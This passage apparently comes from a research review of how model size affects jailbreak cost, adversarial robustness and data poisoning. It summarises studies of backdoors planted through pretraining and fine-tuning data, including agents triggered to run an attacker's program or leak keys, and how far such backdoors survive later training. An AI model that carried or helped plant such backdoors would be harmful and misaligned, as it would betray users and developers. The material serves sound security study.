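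The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, so they conclude that attackers have the advantage. The slope compares how fast each side's compute needs grow, not how much compute each side uses in total. It was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The curves for larger models were also higher and further to the left, so with the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. A defender who increases both training and model size therefore moves to a higher curve. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, even if the slope for each size stayed below 1. That is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and it covers only attacks similar to the ones they were trained against.

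### What a successful attack costs

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing power it takes to jailbreak chatbots. They tested Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, allowing ten steps per request. Another model judged the responses.

The experiments compared greedy coordinate gradient with two attacks that use less computing power. In one, a second language model rewrote the request after each failure. In the other, a program picked at random from a fixed set of ways to disguise the request, such as role play or encoding. In the table, "cost" is the average computing power per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, by the time half the requests had succeeded. "Success" is the share of requests that had succeeded after ten steps.

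| Parameters | Gradient search: cost | Success | Rewriting: cost | Success | Disguises: cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

Going by success rates alone, the largest model resists the gradient search moderately well and has almost no protection against the other two attacks. The resources an attacker needs show larger differences, rising twentyfold for the gradient search and 2.8-fold for the disguises from the smallest model to the largest. But an attacker can choose the least demanding method, so a model may still be easy to jailbreak even if attacking it with gradients takes many resources.

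Much of the twentyfold rise comes from how they measure compute. Each step of the search runs the target model on 128 prompts, and the compute for each run is proportional to the number of parameters, so the same number of steps would take up to about 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times larger. Unlike Howe and colleagues, they did not divide by the compute used for pretraining. The figures for the disguises understate the effect of size because they include the compute used by the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and needs about the same amount whichever model is under attack.

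The success rates also include requests that a model would have answered without any attack, which probably makes the smallest chatbot look easier to attack than it is. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot in the study by Howe and colleagues refused about 56% of harmful questions, while the 14-billion-parameter one refused about 98%.

### Size and safety training

Chatbots of different sizes often differ in their safety training too. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chatbots were consistently harder to attack than smaller ones, which was not true of the classifiers. They believe this is because the chatbots had been through safety training and larger models learn more from each training example.

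Ehghaghi and colleagues showed how much training can matter when size stays the same. They attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. Within ten steps, the gradient search succeeded on 100% of requests to the pretrained version, 31% after supervised training, 52% after preference training, and 54% after the final reinforcement learning. The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is much wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 chatbots.

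Training can also make a model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. The rewriting attack succeeded on 75% of requests to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot with extra safety training, compared with 98% for the ordinary version. The gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests to the version with extra training, compared with 36% for the ordinary one. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to safety training on attacks written in natural language, which look very different from the token strings that a gradient search finds.

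Differences in safety training make it hard to draw conclusions about size from models of different families. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the greedy coordinate gradient attack succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% to GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion. They conclude that attacks become less successful as models grow, but each of the three models came from a different company with its own safety training. The scoring method also affected the results, and the rate for the smallest model was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

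Other comparisons found no steady trend. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and jailbreak success across seven chatbots, too few for the result to be statistically significant. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were middle-sized, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that score chatbot answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but one attack, which inserted sentences into the text, worked better on larger models.

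*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A larger target may therefore look safer if an experiment always uses the same attacking model, even though a real attacker could switch to a better one.

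None of these experiments reproduces the full defences of a commercial system, including its filters, but filters can also fail. Howe and colleagues used a random sample of inputs to test a filter that blocks improbable text, and BEAST's suffixes got past it.

Commercial adversarial training can also be far more extensive than the training in these studies. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies commonly use automated attackers to generate prompt injections for this training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against many defending models at once and then used in the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. The project used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Results from a Pythia classifier trained for a few rounds on 1,000 examples are a poor guide to how such a system will perform.

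### Image recognition

For image models, one study does report a clear benefit from size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. With N as the number of parameters, their best fit for the average attack success rate, in per cent, was

141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀(N).

This gives about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Larger models had usually trained on more pictures, so the researchers also fitted a formula that separates the two effects. In that formula, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times as many pictures lowered it by only 0.5 points.

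However, none of the six types of attack used by Zimmerli and colleagues searches for a model's weaknesses. One makes random changes to colour, contrast and brightness, and another applies standard corruptions such as noise and blur. Two lay geometric patterns over the picture, one adds objects to it, and one uses artistic versions of the subject. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work. The formula therefore describes how well models cope with unusual or damaged pictures, and even for these pictures the trend may not hold within every model family. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger DINOv2 models coped better with common corruptions, while larger CLIP models generally coped worse.

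The advantage of size can disappear under optimised attacks. In the tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger DINOv2 models were more robust, and the largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used gradients to attack three models from the same family, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, changing each colour value by no more than 3/255. The models had to find matching photographs. Their average precision was 84% to 89% on unaltered pictures, but it was below 1.6% for every model under each of three attacks.

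With a defence in place, model size again made a difference, but larger models did not always do better. Belousov and colleagues reduced each colour channel to three levels before passing the image to the model, which disrupts small alterations. Against their strongest attack, prepared without knowledge of this step, the smallest model recovered to 72% and the largest to 89%. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a different defence on defect detection and found that the smallest DINOv2 model held up best.

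Adversarial training has been studied for longer in image classifiers. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They also found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it does ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) drew on 238 training runs and concluded that further progress would require more efficient training algorithms and better network designs, not just more scale.

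*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used optimised attacks to test a selection of classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist altered images. The results show how much the training method matters. In one family, accuracy under attack rose with size, from 43.1% at 26 million parameters to 47.0% at 46 million and 49.6% at 104 million. But a classifier from another family reached 50.1% with 29 million parameters. Two classifiers with the same design and 88 million parameters each, trained by different teams, scored 38.8% and 53.1%.

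## Experiments on poisoned pretraining data

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack would still work if the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while the models and their training data grew.

### The same 250 documents at every size

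The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, to test how the amount of text matters when model size is fixed. Each of the 72 models had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals is measurable only after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

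They measured success by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n).

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had picked each token from 20 equally likely ones. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than random text. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the continuations. The average without the trigger was roughly 10 to 50. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was visibly worse after an increase of that size.

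The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves showing how the backdoor developed during training. The last two columns of the table give approximate values from those curves for the models trained with 250 poisoned documents.

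| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Perplexity starts to rise | Rise late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% of the way through | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. If the attack had needed the same share of poisoned training data for the largest model as for the smallest, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

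The poison was spread evenly through training, so the point at which a model began to change can be converted into the number of poisoned documents it had seen. The smallest model had seen about 190 when its perplexity began to rise, and the others between 110 and 150. With 500 poisoned documents in the data, all four models began to change 20–25% of the way through training, after seeing 100 to 125 of them. This explains why a total of 100 was too few. The results also give no sign that larger models need more poison, at least within this range of sizes.

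The extra runs help separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of model size. The 600-million-parameter model developed the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Across the wider range of model sizes, larger models also trained on more text. Larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this may have partly offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. In the toy model, where only poisoned examples push a weight upwards, the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant even without this effect.

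An average rise in perplexity doesn't show how often the trigger worked, since a few extremely random continuations can raise the average as much as many mildly random ones.

### Switching to German

The second pretraining experiment used a subtler behaviour and a measure that is easier to interpret. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned texts that switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered continuations in which the model switched language. They also checked that the model kept to English without the trigger and after phrases that looked like the trigger.

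Researchers varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean text came between those examples. The amount of earlier training also made little difference. The researchers took copies of a model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each on the same poisoned data at the same learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training). All three had learned the backdoor well after four fully poisoned steps.

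Souly and colleagues found that poison packed densely into training batches needed more examples to reach the same success rate. At each step, Pythia's training program processes a batch of 1,024 text sequences and adjusts the parameters once. 1,024 poisoned sequences are therefore used up in two adjustments if they make up half of each poisoned batch, or about ten if they make up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. An attacker on the web can't choose the batches, but scattered documents would rarely end up in the same one anyway.

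Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. Much of that gap may come from the dense packing, so the two experiments don't show how many scattered documents the German backdoor would need. The amount of clean data mattered little in both experiments, but the number of poisoned samples needed is not always 250.

When training continued on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded. In one test, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. Some models had also begun to switch language after phrases that merely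 resembled the trigger. Clean training removed this side effect much faster than it removed the backdoor, which helped the attacker. On eight standard tests of ability, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

### What Souly and colleagues left open

Souly and colleagues describe the behaviours they tested as a narrow subset of backdoors and leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that write insecure code or bypass safety restrictions. The pretraining experiments did not include realistic post-training, which might remove a backdoor before anyone uses the model.

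It is also unclear how far the trend continues above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues' conclusion that attacks become easier as models scale up depends on it continuing.

Documents may also not be the right unit for measuring the size of an attack. All the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment were made the same way, so the results can't separate the effect of 250 documents from that of 420,000 tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer.

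### A harder behaviour needs more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one of the complex behaviours that the earlier study had left for future work. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent write a command that would download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

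An attempt counted as a success if at least one of 32 responses to a prompt contained the command. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The command appeared in 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of individual responses, respectively.

In these runs, larger models were clearly easier to poison. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Souly and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments for this design.

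Hu and colleagues also ran tests with fixed numbers of poisoned documents, training each model on an amount of text suited to its size. The next table shows the results for the rare string after all post-training, again counting an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of 32 responses.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
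| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents gave 0% at all three sizes. These documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, averaging about 200 tokens, judging by the shares that Hu and colleagues report. By that estimate, 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but they still had almost no effect.

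The table doesn't show whether a larger fixed number would work equally well at every size, because each figure comes from a single training run and results varied widely by chance. In three otherwise identical runs of the largest model with 0.1% poison, the rare string worked on between 3.8% and 20.0% of prompts. The 20.8% in the bottom row may therefore be unusually high by chance.

The wording of the poison mattered at least as much as its quantity. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger with ordinary prose that described this behavior as fact. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command on 3.2% of prompts after training on the conversations and 92.7% after training on the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can overwrite a response pattern more easily than a belief.

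Some fine-tuning studies have also found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not fixed. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, and in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the minimum number of poisoned examples appeared to depend on the batch size.

### Changing a preference without a trigger

Some poisoning needs no trigger because the attacker wants to change what the model tells everyone. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed short questions with answers praising the chosen company into the training data. They measured how often a model gave a new statement favouring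 that company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52–55% of the time.

Graf and colleagues set the poison as a share of the text, but the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the model sizes. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so a 0.01% share was about 260,000 poisoned tokens, which raised the preference by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model saw about 280,000 poisoned tokens at a 0.001% share, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. Ten times as much poison raised the preference by 18.6 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger. For these two models, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, although the shares differed tenfold.

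The match is looser for other pairs. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. But at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which received 20 times as many poisoned tokens. This suggests that the effect depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data.

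Adding more poison eventually stopped increasing the effect. The largest model favoured the chosen company 71.2% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and 71.5% at 0.1%. Each experiment used only 40 poisoned question-and-answer pairs, repeated many times, so a more varied set might have had a stronger effect. Later instruction training removed most of the effect in the larger models.

### Medical misinformation

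An attacker could also insert false medical claims without a trigger, and these could do more harm than a preference for an aircraft maker. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with AI-written medical misinformation, producing 150,000 false articles within 24 hours. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's best-known result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles about vaccines made the model produce 4.8% more harmful content.

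One million tokens is 0.001% of the corpus and a little over twice the amount of poison in the 250-document experiment. Despite the similar scale, the two attacks had different effects. A successful gibberish backdoor drastically changes a model's output whenever the trigger appears. The vaccine experiment modestly increased harmful answers, but the change could affect anyone who asked about vaccines. Ordinary testing may also miss this increase. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that models corrupted with medical misinformation could still do well on common benchmarks.

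The vaccine result comes from a single amount of training text, so it doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned articles or on their share of the text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same effect would take 200,000 articles if it depends on the share, but only 2,000 if it depends on the number.

### When clean data contradicts the poison

A fixed number of poisoned documents would probably not be enough for well-known facts. Clean documents don't directly contradict a backdoor, because they never show what should follow its rare trigger. But every accurate page on vaccines contradicts a false claim about them, and a larger corpus contains more of those pages.

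Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a model repeats claims as often as it has read them. With k false documents and m true ones on the same question, it gives the false answer with probability

k / (k + m).

If there are 2,000 false documents and 18,000 true ones, the model gives the false answer 10% of the time. If the corpus grows tenfold, to 180,000 true documents, the same 2,000 false ones produce that answer only 1.1% of the time, and the attacker needs 20,000 to get back to 10%. For an obscure subject with only 200 true documents, 2,000 false ones produce the false answer 91% of the time, and still 50% after the corpus grows tenfold. If the attacker uses a trigger that nobody else uses, there are no competing documents (m = 0), so growth makes no difference. By this reasoning, a false fact's effect depends on its share of the text on that subject, which can be large even when its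 share of the whole corpus is tiny.

Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile and found that words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. So an attacker would probably find it easier to mislead a model about a little-known drug than about high blood pressure.

Real models don't simply reproduce the frequencies of answers in their training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In its main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers followed a coherent rule, models of every size tested showed no preference. Random mistakes are at a disadvantage because their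 probability is split among many different wrong answers. A poisoner could avoid that disadvantage by repeating one consistent falsehood, although models did prefer the correct answers to those from one coherent rule of another kind, for reasons still unknown.

The amount of poison needed also depends on what the model already knows. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in existing models by training them further on synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. This typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more for the least plausible claims. The models saw these documents after pretraining, so the numbers don't apply directly to poison scattered through a web corpus, but they do suggest that the number of documents needed depends on the claim.

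Contradiction may also correct only part of a falsehood. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models did not retain the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. In a separate task, models that answered a factual question correctly could still lean towards the false answer when making a decision that depended on the fact, so testing them only with factual questions would miss this effect.

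## Experiments on whether backdoors survive later training

Before releasing a model, developers put it through post-training, which changes the same parameters that would hold a backdoor and so may erase it. Souly and colleagues did not settle whether their 250-document backdoor would survive this training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

### Two studies from 2024

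In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors stayed active after clean safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models.

Someone who can only put text on the web could not copy this method. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the poisoning took place entirely after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. They instead poisoned the pretraining data of models in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, and 0.1% of the text was poison, made up of sample conversations with one of four aims. They then used clean supervised training and preference training to turn the models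 into chatbots.

| Aim | Trigger | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Reveal a private prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt's tokens that leak, best of ten tries | More than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe answers | No consistent difference from clean models |
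| Favour a product or a false comparison | No | Which of two answers the model finds more likely | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if poisoned chatbots still differed measurably from clean ones after post-training. Attacks with three of the four aims met that standard. Most of the attacks were hard to measure before the models had learned to hold a conversation, so the results don't show how much of each effect post-training removed.

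The third aim could have failed for two reasons. Safety training may have overwritten the backdoor, which would conflict with what Hubinger and colleagues found. But the trigger still changed the poisoned chatbots' behaviour, often turning their answers into broken text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too little pretraining to learn to answer a harmful request coherently, in which case there was no working jailbreak for safety training to erase.

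In tests with smaller amounts of the gibberish poison, 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was enough for the effect to persist. Model size made a clear difference only for the attack that made models reveal their prompts, which worked better on larger models.

### A command that outlasts post-training

Hu and colleagues put their command-writing agents through a longer course of clean training. They began with supervised training on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, and about 15,000 examples of safe answers. They then used preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

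The next table shows how often the agents still wrote the attacker's command at the end of training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Parameters | File path: at least 1 of 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
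| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Researchers call the 32-try measure Pass@32. Hu and colleagues chose it because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command on a single try, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

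1 − (1 − p)³².

In one run of the largest model, the rare string worked on 3.96% of single tries. At that rate, the formula gives a 73% chance of at least one success in 32 tries, but the command appeared at least once on only 20.0% of prompts. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the command appeared in about one response in five.

Clean training did not weaken the backdoor overall. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the Pass@32 rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with single runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after supervised training and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format of the test prompts. A model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned this format, so its responses don't reveal what it has learned about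 the trigger. With the rare string, the rate went from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same three later stages.

Models trained without the poison never wrote the command. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger. Their scores on standard tests after pretraining were within one percentage point of the clean models' scores. The file paths in the main test had never appeared in the poison but worked as well as paths that had, so the agents had apparently learned to react to the company's name in any path.

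These results required a lot of poison. In a smaller test, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. With 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) and in about 22 of 32,000 responses, in a single run of the largest model. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the poison probably had an effect.

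Souly and colleagues used longer documents for their gibberish backdoor and measured its success before any post-training, so its results contrast less with the failure of the 250-document attack than they seem to. Even so, an attacker who wants a specific command to survive post-training appears to need far more than 250 documents like those Hu and colleagues wrote.

Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success was still rising at the largest model size they tried. They acknowledge they could not test this. Commercial developers often add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how this stage would affect the poison.

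### A preference that fades in larger models

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. After planting a preference for one company over another, they fine-tuned all five models on the same clean set of chat and safety examples. They then repeated the comparison of statements with the company names swapped. The shift in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a model trained with 0.1% poison and a clean model of the same size. The last column is the shift after fine-tuning divided by the shift before it.

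| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The preference was about equally strong in all five models before fine-tuning, so the difference arose afterwards. At the two lower poisoning rates, the share of the preference that remained fell from about 60% in the smallest model to about 20% in the largest. The scores are based on three pairs of companies with 20 test comparisons each, so a gap of one or two points, such as the one between the two largest models, may be due to chance.

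Part of the drop may also come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its poison before fine-tuning, then in the finished model's chat format afterwards. A preference tied to the old format would seem to fade even if fine-tuning had not changed it. Hu and colleagues had the reverse problem, since their early test used a format that the model did not yet know, which hides what clean training removes.

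### Backdoors planted during post-training

A backdoor planted in the supervised fine-tuning examples goes through fewer stages of clean training afterward than one planted earlier. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether those stages remove it. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. In a small share of these 4,500, they added a trigger sentence and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

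Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero in all four models. This happened with reinforcement learning against a separate preference model, and also with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that needs no separate model. In the simpler method, each training example is a pair of answers to one request, and the loss is

−log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

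Δ measures how much the log-probability of the better answer, minus that of the worse one, has risen since the start of training. Sanderson and colleagues set β to 0.1. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when Δ is 0, and 0.13 when Δ reaches 20. Training lowers the loss by making the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The clean pairs came from a harmlessness dataset, so training on them directly opposed the behaviour the backdoor was meant to produce. The trigger was also an ordinary English sentence, so a harmful request ending with it looked much like the requests in the clean pairs. This similarity probably helped the training generalize to requests containing the trigger.

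Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They cite runs in which they also poisoned the preference data. With reinforcement learning, poisoned preferences alone had almost no effect, but they worked on the larger models when the supervised examples were also poisoned. But those runs included no clean preference training between the two attacks. When they added a clean stage of direct preference optimisation, the later poison failed to restore the backdoor. At least for that attack, the clean stage seems to have removed nearly all of the backdoor.

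Other backdoors planted by fine-tuning have been harder to remove. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who downloads a backdoored model and trains it further to fix software bugs. The backdoor made the model send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker, and at first it worked every time. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised training, it still worked on 8% of triggered inputs in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

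These rates do not rise or fall steadily with model size, and the largest model is hard to compare by size because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Each rate comes from 100 test inputs, so changes of one percentage point are not meaningful. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but even this could be chance.

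Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to explain why clean supervised training erodes a backdoor. Let g be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and b the gradient of the loss on the backdoor's behaviour. A clean training step moves the parameters θ by −ηg, and the backdoor's loss L becomes approximately

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g·b).

If g and b point in opposing directions, g·b is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step does not change the backdoor. This happened in the toy model without weight decay, where clean examples did not change the trigger's weight.

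Reinforcement learning may remove so little because it rewards or penalises only what a model does during training. If the trigger never appears there, the model never sends the file and is never penalised for it. Zhan and colleagues note that the backdoors for writing insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. One of them became slightly stronger, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

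A supplier who controls the whole model can also prepare a backdoor to withstand later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the final success rate was 76% instead of 20%. Someone who only posts text on the web could not adjust the model this way.

Survival rates also varied in further experiments. In Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating safety training on clean data cut one backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% in a 4-billion-parameter model, but left it high in a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), clean preference training on mathematics weakened an attack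 on a 3-billion-parameter model but left its success rate above 50%, and also made the model worse at reasoning.

### Why the findings on size disagree

Hu and colleagues report how well the attack works at the end of training, while Graf and colleagues report how much of the original effect is left. A model can score higher on one measure and lower on the other. For example, if a small model learns a backdoor with strength 10 and keeps 40% of it, it ends at 4. If a large model learns the backdoor with strength 60 and keeps 15%, it ends at 9, even though it lost a greater share. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their results could also be explained by larger models learning the association more strongly to begin with, and the study has no reliable measurement from before post-training to distinguish the two explanations.

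This cannot be the whole explanation, because the final effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments also shrank as size increased, from 7.4 points to 2.6.

Hu and colleagues gave every model in their main experiment the same amount of training text, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text and therefore more poison. The extra poison should have helped the preference survive in the larger models, which makes its decline more surprising. The fixed amount of text is more likely to explain the rise that Hu and colleagues found. The steady rise disappeared in their runs with 50,000 documents and text scaled to model size, but these were single runs, so the evidence is weak.

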